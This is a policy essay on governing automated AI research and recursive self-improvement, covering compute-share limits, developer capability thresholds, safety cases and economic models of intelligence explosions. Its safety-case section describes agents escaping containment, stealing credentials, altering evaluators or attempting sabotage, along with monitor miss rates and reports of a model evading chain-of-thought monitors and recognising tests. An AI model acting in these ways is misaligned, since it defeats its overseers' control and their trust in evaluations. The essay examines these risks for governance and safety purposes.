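Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the institute argue that these measures would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. They fear that without preparation, a frightened public might demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres. The AI Futures Project agrees on the need to prepare but warns against waiting, because by the time everyone accepts that AI has automated programming, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones. It would therefore begin with a trial in which companies devote 5–20% of their compute to published safety research. That seems a reasonable middle course, because the trial would be easy to reverse and would show whether auditors can verify what share of a company's compute goes to a given use.

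No law in force by December 2026 appears to limit the share of compute that a company can give to automated AI research. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) offers only "an early outline" of possible legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement. Barkha Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) reports that his outline would let regulators block internal training as well as commercial releases. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders instead proposed a flexible limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence. Casar called blog posts "nice" in response to Amodei's essay but said laws are better, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts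 and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already order companies to slow down, with almost no preparation. Some options might need approval from Congress, as might a new agency with the power to compel audits.

### Competition with China

The most common objection is that a limit in the US would let China win. How much time the US has depends on its lead. Amodei puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, while the AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months. But the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on another model's answers). The US could also speed up again if China came close.

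On these estimates, a limit in the US alone could gain about a year of extra time, the low end of what Amodei hopes for. An agreement with China could gain several years or even decades. Slowing down first might also give the US a larger lead when it matters most, if American companies used the time to improve their security. They can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they rushed to build a very powerful model, China might steal it soon afterwards.

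This reply is plausible, but the government would have to know how quickly China was catching up, and Chinese companies would have little reason to reveal their progress. Officials would also have to resist using every Chinese advance as a reason to lift the limit.

A reader of Fist and Khan's article raised a different problem, that a plan to extend the US lead seems to contradict a plan to slow down. The institute's seven recommendations in this area avoid much of this contradiction. Five of them involve controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, tracking chip sales, preventing distillation or protecting models from theft, and none of these requires faster research in the US. The other two would help companies build data centres and get electricity for them, which would increase total compute and therefore the amount of research that any fixed percentage limit allows.

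Chip controls may make an agreement harder to reach, however. Amodei wants to keep them while seeking cooperation on safety, and the *Global Times* has already described his plan as a way to hold China back.

### A surge when the limits end

Companies would keep their processors during a slowdown and could turn them back to research when it ended. The AI Futures Project compares this unused capacity to dry tinder. Suppose a company's total compute doubles during two years under the 70–25–5 split, and the government then lifts the rule. Capability research could jump from the equivalent of 10% of the company's compute to 60% almost immediately. It would then have twice as much compute as before the limit, along with any better algorithms researchers had found in the meantime.

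The AI Futures Project considers the surge in research after a limit ends a bigger problem for international agreements, which could last much longer and leave far more compute available to switch to research. To address this, *AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which a country that broke the agreement would risk losing its computers. A domestic limit might last only a year, so the surge would be smaller, but ending the limit gradually would still be safer. If the government let the research share rise by five percentage points a month, it would take 11 months to go from 5% to 60%, and officials could stop the increase if something went wrong.

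### Abuse by governments

A government that can slow AI companies can also punish one that it dislikes or protect one that it favours. This concern is realistic, because the US government had already shown its power over individual companies in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model after officials judged that it had similar abilities. Because of this risk, one of the Institute for Progress's criteria is that a policy should not create regulatory machinery that is likely to be misused.

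The AI Futures Project considers compute shares safer than a risk ceiling in this respect. A 70% minimum is the same for every company, and if an official takes a bribe to ignore a violation, records of how the company used its processors could prove the violation. With a risk ceiling, an assessor could stop one company's work by raising its risk estimate from 0.8% to 1.2%, and bias in that estimate would be very hard to prove.

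Equal shares would still affect companies unequally. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily fill 70% of its processors with customer requests, while a newer company with few customers might have to leave many idle. Established companies could therefore have a selfish reason to support the rule. Exempting companies below a fixed amount of total compute would help, and fixing the amount would prevent officials from granting exemptions as favours. Similarly, the government would have less room to change the minimum shares for one company's benefit if it published in advance which test results would raise or lower them.

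## Making permission depend on capability thresholds and safety cases

A fixed compute share restricts harmless research as tightly as dangerous research. A conditional limit would let a company automate its research until evidence showed that its systems had reached a stated level of capability or acceleration. The company would then have to add safeguards, and stop if they were not good enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found this pattern in three developers' policies, which set conditions for halting development if safeguards prove insufficient.

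People who disagree about the danger can still agree on a rule like this. If self-improvement stalls, no company reaches the threshold and the rule requires little beyond testing. If it accelerates, the rule takes effect at the point where the danger begins. Medical and safety research can continue at full speed in the meantime.

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) that AI should not control the development of its successors with little practical human oversight. He supports laws to prevent this. But he considers it a fairly narrow risk and worries that fear of it will lead to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a problem, even though the field has long worked that way. A well-placed threshold would separate the risky case from ordinary AI-assisted research, but the leading developers set quite different thresholds.

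### How the developers define their thresholds

OpenAI said in May 2026 that its Preparedness Framework was still the basis for how it manages the most serious risks from advanced AI. The framework's April 2025 edition has two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical. The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two. Anthropic has one threshold, which its models can reach by two routes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have changed their wording since 2025.

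| Threshold | What reaches it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A model can fully automate AI research, shown either by superhuman research ability or by a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
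| Anthropic, automated research | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, and a delay in some competitive situations |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
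| Google DeepMind, automation | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | The same, with stricter security |

Some of these definitions concern a model's ability, and others concern the pace of research. A company can test a model's ability before using it, but can measure a change in pace only after it has happened. Google DeepMind therefore also sets alert thresholds, which should give a warning before a model reaches the level itself. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council then review and approve a response plan.

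OpenAI's two levels are far apart. A model reaches High when it amounts to giving every researcher a good assistant, and Critical when it can do the research without them. A loop that did 80% of the research would fall between the two, and the same rules would apply to it as to one that had just reached High.

GPT-6 Astra fell short of High in OpenAI's debugging test, but in November 2026 its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became OpenAI's first publicly released model rated High for self-improvement. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol was rated lower. These ratings come from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI's wording does not rule out that an unreleased model had already reached High inside the company, where a research loop would normally run.

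Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that before OpenAI's staff used Astra more widely, the company tested Astra's behaviour, isolated its research environments better and built Control Room, a central system that monitors its models' activity and can stop them. These measures go beyond the basic security requirement in the table. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for admitting that the model is at High, but doubts that the precautions would be enough when it mattered most.

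Reaching the next level would halt development, so OpenAI needs a reliable way to detect it. The system card has separate sections on tests for Critical ability in biology and cybersecurity, but none for self-improvement.

### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in its current version, 3.4, on 8 July. It was still the latest version in early November, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Under this policy, "dramatic acceleration" has two conditions:

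- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the normal rate. The new rate has to be double both what the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research or engineering is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. Progress must also seem likely to speed up even more if the trend continues.

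In Anthropic's example of doubling, a company in a normal year triples its training compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, which together are worth nine times as much compute. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9, or 81 times as much.

AI that speeds up research does not make chips arrive sooner. If compute only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year for the total gain to reach 81-fold. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one, so the test is harder to meet than it sounds. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

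Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count it as dramatic acceleration if AI did much of the research but progress was no faster than before because new ideas had become so hard to find. This applies even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI, because the speedup from AI and the growing difficulty of research could go on cancelling each other out. A company could therefore hand most of its research to AI without meeting the test, as long as it still needed some of its human researchers. The AI could still sabotage that research, but the policy has a separate threshold for that danger.

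In early November, Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the dramatic-acceleration test, and Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has already met it.

### What Anthropic must do after crossing the threshold

Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. Its firmest duty is to get outside review of some of the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. If a report covers a model past the threshold, and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the risk themselves, Anthropic must show the full text to at least one outside reviewer, removing only what it has to for legal reasons. It asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days, but does not yet require the review to finish before its board considers the report.

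Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations:

- If it is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise ends if it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with similar models have good safety arguments, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

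Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, which may be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

The original policy was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. The May 2025 version still barred the company from deploying or even storing a model unless the model was well below the thresholds or the required safeguards were ready.

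Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, in February 2026, and now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful company paused while the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. This worry is reasonable for a single company, but every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, no threshold will stop any of them.

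Anthropic's plans at this threshold include an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. This would be valuable for supervising a research loop, but the plans come largely from a safety roadmap whose goals the company describes as public targets, not hard commitments.

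### Preparing before a threshold

A threshold is of little use if a company notices too late that a model has crossed it, or has no safeguards ready. If the rate of progress has doubled, the six months between Risk Reports contain a year of progress at the old rate. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. This shortens the gap, but only after the company has recognised the problem.

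Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks that AI developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to brake later. He made this case in lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). If he is right, waiting for clear evidence of danger could mean that nobody is ready to act on it when it comes.

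Earlier thresholds with milder duties would address part of this concern, and Anthropic suggests they might make sense. For example, one such threshold could require a company to rehearse shutting down its research agents once they do a quarter of its research, long before progress doubles.

### Safety cases for training runs

Anthropic no longer lists exact safeguards for each level in its industry-wide recommendations. Instead, it asks developers for a strong argument that a system is safe, which is the idea behind a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries used such cases before AI developers took an interest in them.

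*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using safety cases to decide whether to develop a model as well as whether to deploy it, and counted training as part of development. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers have safety cases covering alignment training, containment and monitoring before they begin frontier training runs. The timing matters because a model can run code and use tools during training, months before anyone decides whether to release it.

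Before running a loop like the one Tang and colleagues built, in which AI agents supervise another model's training for two weeks, the developers would have to argue that neither the agents nor the new model is likely to pursue dangerous goals. They could test the agents before the run, but the new model would not exist yet. One solution is to stop the run at fixed intervals, test the latest copy of the new model and continue only if it passes. These tests are less convincing if the model can recognise them, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of doing so than GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's excerpts.

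For containment, the developers should assume that the alignment training has failed, and must show that the agents still can't escape their environment, steal credentials or alter the evaluator. This is hard to show for a model that is good at hacking. Infobae reported that in an OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But no model broke into a fully protected target, so strong containment may still be possible. OpenAI also cut off internet access for its most capable models before resuming their training, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

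The monitoring has to catch an escape or sabotage attempt early enough to stop it. Developers can test this by planting attempts. If the monitor catches all 300 planted attempts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Developers would need about 3,000 attempts without a miss to lower that limit to 0.1%. Either result would apply only to attempts similar to the planted ones. Some monitors read the model's written reasoning, and in some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading them.

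A safety case can combine these arguments into an estimate of total risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agents attempt serious sabotage during the run, a 10% chance that an attempt gets past containment and a 5% chance that the monitor misses it. If the failures are independent, the chance of undetected sabotage outside containment is one in 20,000. But an agent clever enough to break out may also be good at evading the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the attempts that get past containment, the risk is one in 2,000.

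A research loop also changes as it runs, so a safety case for its first version may not hold for later ones. The case should state what the loop may modify, how much compute it may use and how large a rise in ability the case covers. If the loop exceeds any of these limits, it should stop until the developers have updated the case. The self-modification gate and the run budget can enforce some of these limits, and their records would then be part of the evidence for the case.

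Anthropic warns that AI systems past its automated-research threshold might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence, and it recommends very high standards of evidence in that case. For instance, a developer could have people rerun a sample of the tests on separate computers instead of accepting an AI-written summary.

### Which loops need stronger safeguards

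Nobody would write a full safety case for an overnight run of Karpathy's loop, so developers need a way to decide which loops require one. The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, is trying to develop practical thresholds for this. The institute says there is still no consensus on what should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

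Its director for AI security research, Krystal Jackson, has published *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series on the problem. Jackson asks how to separate routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A configuration here is how a developer sets up the whole system, as opposed to the ability of one model.

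One starting point is the institute's definition of recursive self-improvement, which requires an AI system to make itself meaningfully more capable and then use the improved version to make further improvements. Karpathy's loop and Tang and colleagues' loop don't meet this definition because in each, the AI system improves a model other than itself. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold does meet it if the rewriting makes the agent significantly better.

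The definition doesn't determine which loops are dangerous. A weak agent that rewrites its scaffold in a sealed container may need few precautions, while a very capable model that designs training runs for a different model may need many. It makes sense to consider the capability of the model running the loop, what it can access, and whether a person approves its changes before they take effect.

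Anthropic already requires its Risk Reports to cover any internal model it is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This rule depends on how the company uses a model, which it can check from its own records without a difficult test of the model's abilities.

Assessing the whole configuration could also reveal risks that tests of individual models miss. The institute expects self-improvement to emerge gradually from better models, tools and ways of coordinating agents. OpenAI rated Astra and Sol separately, but a system in which Astra directed thousands of Sol agents might do research that neither model could do alone.

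### Who checks the developers

The obvious weakness of these policies is that the companies write the thresholds, test themselves against them and can change them. Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. It split the threshold in two in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and revised the threshold again in April and July. The July revision narrowed the threshold four months before Anthropic told investors that it might soon cross it.

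The revisions aren't proof of bad faith. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and even the narrower version did not leave the company safely below the threshold. Companies may also gain from announcing that they have crossed a threshold. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that the intelligence explosion is one of the promises behind the AI boom, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

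Outsiders have little information to settle such questions. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no systematic reporting by the leading companies on how much of their research is automated or how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments. Some policies also cover internal systems less than released ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new legal requirements, applies to released models, but to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when they get around oversight.

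The main remedy the companies propose is embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026. These evaluators would have the same access as employees, so they could read the logs, rerun the tests and question the researchers. This would make it harder for a company to report only favourable results.

METR's study of research at Anthropic is the best published example of what such access can achieve. METR investigated for several months, and its November report gave outsiders an independent estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's work. But Cotra notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Salvaggio reports that the company feared other developers would copy its techniques, and describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important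 points, though that is better than having only Anthropic's word.

As of early December, neither company appears to have published a full account of who its embedded evaluators are, what they can see and what they may disclose. Mowshowitz complains that the evaluators lack the promised access, which suggests that the commitments are only partly in effect.

Even full access would not give the evaluators power to stop a run. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy decide whether the safety evidence is adequate and whether development continues. The company says it would probably be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all leading developers. That would need a law or a binding agreement, as the AI Futures Project's risk ceiling would. The companies could take a smaller step now by letting the evaluators announce when a threshold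 has been crossed.

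## The case that the loop will slow by itself, and what that means for compute limits

Thresholds, safety cases and outside evaluators all take effort, and much of it would be wasted if self-improving loops slowed down by themselves. Sceptics expect them to, because today's agents are much better at engineering than at open-ended research. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and testing ideas takes scarce computing power however many AI researchers a company has. If the sceptics are right, a strict limit imposed now would mainly delay useful products and medical research.

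The effect of a compute limit also depends on why the loop slows. A cap on experiments would have a large effect if a shortage of experiments holds research back, but little effect if AI labour can replace them.

### Good engineering, poor research

Some of the best evidence for the sceptics comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They devised the shadow evaluation, a test in which an agent works on the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

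The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model built for tabular data has changed too much for the model to handle. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for calls to the model, graphics processors for experiments and full web access.

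The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Nine of the 11 project collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the research went badly, and the original authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

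The agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas too quickly. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly because of small tests, and then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mainly added caveats and narrowed their claims, and neither started again.

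Both agents also spent less than half of their $3,000. A larger budget would probably not have helped them, because they lacked judgement about which experiments were worth running. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for writing, and still made most of the same mistakes.

This evidence is limited. It covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to produce a paper, so they could not simply report failure. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the result may already be out of date. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier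 AI research, a rare example of a developer restricting AI research itself as a subject.

It is also unclear how much a loop needs open-ended research, since Karpathy's loop made useful gains from small changes alone. But such changes may run out, and in one of the training runs Tang and colleagues describe, the agents deployed only small ones.

Salvaggio explains this pattern by pointing out that companies now train models heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check. This has made the models much better at programming and mathematics, but not necessarily at choosing research questions, where no automatic check exists. He also expects a closed loop to converge on a narrow set of ideas, because its agents are copies with the same training. He compares this to a microphone that picks up its own speaker.

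Convergence is a problem, but people may be able to fix it, as Zhang and colleagues seem to have done with their robot-navigation loop.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Even a loop with good judgement could slow as the easy improvements run out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this process in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. (The lead author is Tom Cunningham of METR, not the Cunningham who worked on Anthropic's classifiers.) They start with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much training compute to reach the same ability. They then ask how past improvements affect the rate of new ones.

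Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency makes researchers 0.5% faster at finding further improvements. When efficiency doubles, the absolute rate of improvement rises by about 41%, but the base has doubled, so the percentage growth rate falls by about 29%. Growth keeps slowing unless the company adds researchers or other inputs. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the measured effect of a 1% rise is well below 1%, which is why steady progress has needed ever more research.

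AI adds a second effect, because better algorithms produce better models, which can help find better algorithms. Progress speeds up without extra people or computers only if the two effects together exceed 1% for each 1%. Fully automating research does not guarantee this, because progress will still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

A loop can also accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose training has two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that step's compute to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Some parts of training also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

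The loop could also slow because many past algorithmic improvements worked best in large training runs. If this remains true, a company with a fixed amount of training compute would eventually gain little from better algorithms because it could not train models large enough to benefit from them.

### What early limits would cost

Jeff Clune, who co-founded a company called Recursive Superintelligence, gives a different argument for going ahead. In Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he takes the dangers seriously but gives three reasons to build the technology:

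1. He thinks superintelligence could cure diseases, create abundance and provide almost free education, and that these benefits outweigh the risks.
2. He considers self-improving AI inevitable, so people who care about safety should help to build it.
3. The same methods can make AI safer. He and his colleagues have used them to find weaknesses in models automatically.

The first reason shows that a limit has a real downside, since a rule that halved the pace of progress for a year would delay everything that came afterwards by about six months, including any new treatments. But Clune doesn't estimate how large the risks are, and his company has a stake in the answer. His second reason, like the worry about competition with China, applies more to one person or country deciding alone than to a rule that covers everyone. The third is a good reason to exempt safety research from a limit, which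 several of the proposals already do.

Clune's argument is also hard to combine with the sceptics' case. The enormous benefits he describes depend on AI becoming far more capable, which is less likely to happen soon if the loop stalls. An early limit would then prevent less harm, but also delay fewer benefits.

### How compute and labour combine

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study this with a standard formula from economics:

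Y = (aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is effective research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and a is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ). Compute and labour are complements when this elasticity is below 1, so a shortage of either holds back the work, and substitutes when it is above 1, so plenty of one can compensate for a lack of the other.

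Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company replaces each employee with 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast, so its research labour rises 900-fold. Suppose a = 0.5 and K, L and Y all start at 1.

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula gives:

Y = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/900) ≈ 2

More labour can shrink the second term to almost nothing, but the first term stays the same, so research effort can't more than double, even with a billion AI researchers. If the company then loses half of its experiment compute, its research effort also halves.

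With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5. The square root of 900 is 30, so:

Y = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 30)² ≈ 240

Halving the experiment compute now reduces research effort by only about 2%.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort after labour rises 900-fold | Effect of then halving experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the original | Falls by 50% |
| 1 | 30 times the original | Falls by 29% |
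| 2 | 240 times the original | Falls by 2% |

These cases look much more alike before automation. With K and L both at 1, halving the compute would reduce research effort by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 27% at an elasticity of 2. A company may therefore learn little from past compute shortages about what would happen when labour becomes abundant.

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, and they measured how strongly companies responded by using more compute per employee.

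Their first estimate is 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. For every 1% that pay rose relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.58% more compute per employee.

The second estimate counts experiments instead of raw compute. If an experiment has to be nearly as large as the company's best model to be informative, each one needs more compute as models grow. With this adjustment, the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

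Neither number is reliable. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89, which would make the two inputs mild complements. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used one-third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. A wrong ratio would not change the elasticity if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second.

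The five AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed in March 2024 had mixed views on whether small experiments could replace large ones. The time it takes to write code often limits the number of small experiments, so AI labour could allow many more. But some methods work only at large scale. One researcher pointed out that training on human feedback, which works well for GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have improved GPT-2.

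### What a compute cap would do in each case

A limit on experiment compute works best if the sceptics are right. With an elasticity of 0.5, the limit slows research almost in proportion, but the shortage of experiments would already have prevented an explosion. With an elasticity of 2, research could accelerate dramatically, and the limit would do little to stop it.

However, AI researchers also need compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company can run more of them only by using more compute for inference or making its algorithms more efficient. If a rule halves the compute for both experiments and AI researchers, K and L both fall by half (ignoring the few human researchers), and so does research effort. This is true at any elasticity, so a cap on total research compute has an immediate effect in both cases.

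The AI Futures Project would set a cap of this kind, leaving 5% for capability research, including the agents as well as the experiments. A rule that counted only training runs and experiments would leave a large gap, because a company could use its remaining compute to run AI researchers.

A cut in research effort would probably slow progress less than proportionally. Ten researchers working at the same time usually make less than ten times as much progress as one, because they duplicate work and wait for one another's results. If progress rose only with the square root of effort, cutting effort to a sixth would slow progress by a factor of about 2.4.

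Like a run budget, a fixed cap becomes looser as algorithms improve. Suppose after a year the company can run three times as many AI researchers on the same computers. In the example with an elasticity of 2, its research effort would almost triple, from 240 to about 700. With an elasticity of 0.5, effort would stay at about 2 because experiments would still be scarce. So if compute and labour are substitutes, regulators would have to keep tightening the cap to hold research effort steady.

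The conditions for explosive growth also depend on whether compute and research labor are complements or substitutes. Whitfill and Wu find that if the two are complements and compute is fixed, software alone could cause an explosion only if each improvement made the next proportional gain easier to find. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could also have caused one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If compute and labor are substitutes, an explosion can happen even as ideas become harder to find, provided the growing number of AI researchers more than makes up for it.

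### How large a burst could be

Five researchers told Forethought in interviews that 900 times as much labour might speed up AI progress by 2 to 20 times. If progress rose in line with research effort, this range would match elasticities between 0.5 and about 0.93 in the worked example. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. Five is a small sample, though, and the interviews took place well before the current generation of agents existed.

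Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, try to put odds on the outcome. Their model begins when AI has fully automated AI research at one company. It keeps compute constant and follows only improvements in software, which includes algorithms, training data and scaffolds. Three uncertain numbers drive the result:

- The first is how much automation speeds up software progress at the start. The range is from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
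- The second, called r, is roughly how many times software doubles for each doubling of the research labour behind it. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, and their median is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.
- The third is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They allow between 6 and 16 tenfold gains in efficiency.

They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact figures.

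The result depends heavily on assuming an elasticity of 1. At 0.5, research effort in the worked example can at most double. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to more compute, so software improving twice as fast on a fixed number of computers would only match today's overall pace. If the elasticity is above 1, their estimate may be too low.

The scenario also leaves out limits that developers and governments might impose. The company never pauses to let people understand a new result, check that it is safe or assess the legal risk. The 60% is therefore an estimate of what could happen without such limits, and can't show that they would fail.

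### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress can already keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute. In their model, it can if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1.
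- The response of research to capability is the increase in research productivity from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. There is almost no direct evidence for this number.
- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5, which they take from the relationship between training compute and scores on the index.

Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison with the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At 15% a point, research would have become more than nine times as productive over that gap. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive by April 2026, or about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

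This is reasonable evidence that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, but small changes in the assumptions can reverse that conclusion. The paper also lists another estimate, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year. Using that figure alone, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7%, so the rough 9% would be high enough for the loop to sustain itself.

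Gains could also have accelerated recently without this being visible in an average over 16 points. If the first 12 points had doubled productivity and the last four had doubled it again, the gains over those last four would be about 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep growing as models improve and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### The reply from people who expect rapid feedback

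People who expect fast self-improvement can accept much of the sceptics' case, because a loop that eventually slows could still produce several years' worth of progress first. By Davidson and Houlden's figures, even three years' worth would raise the effective compute behind AI about a thousandfold. If that happened within a year, governments and safety researchers would have little time to react.

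They also have evidence that the weaknesses of current agents are shrinking. Anthropic compared Claude's choices of the next step in a research project with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude's 2025 models did better than the humans half of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. The agents in the shadow evaluations lacked this kind of judgement, although choosing a single next step is easier than directing a six-day project. Salvaggio also reports METR's estimate that most of a recent speedup at Anthropic came from AI, which suggests that a loop can matter before it is fully automatic.

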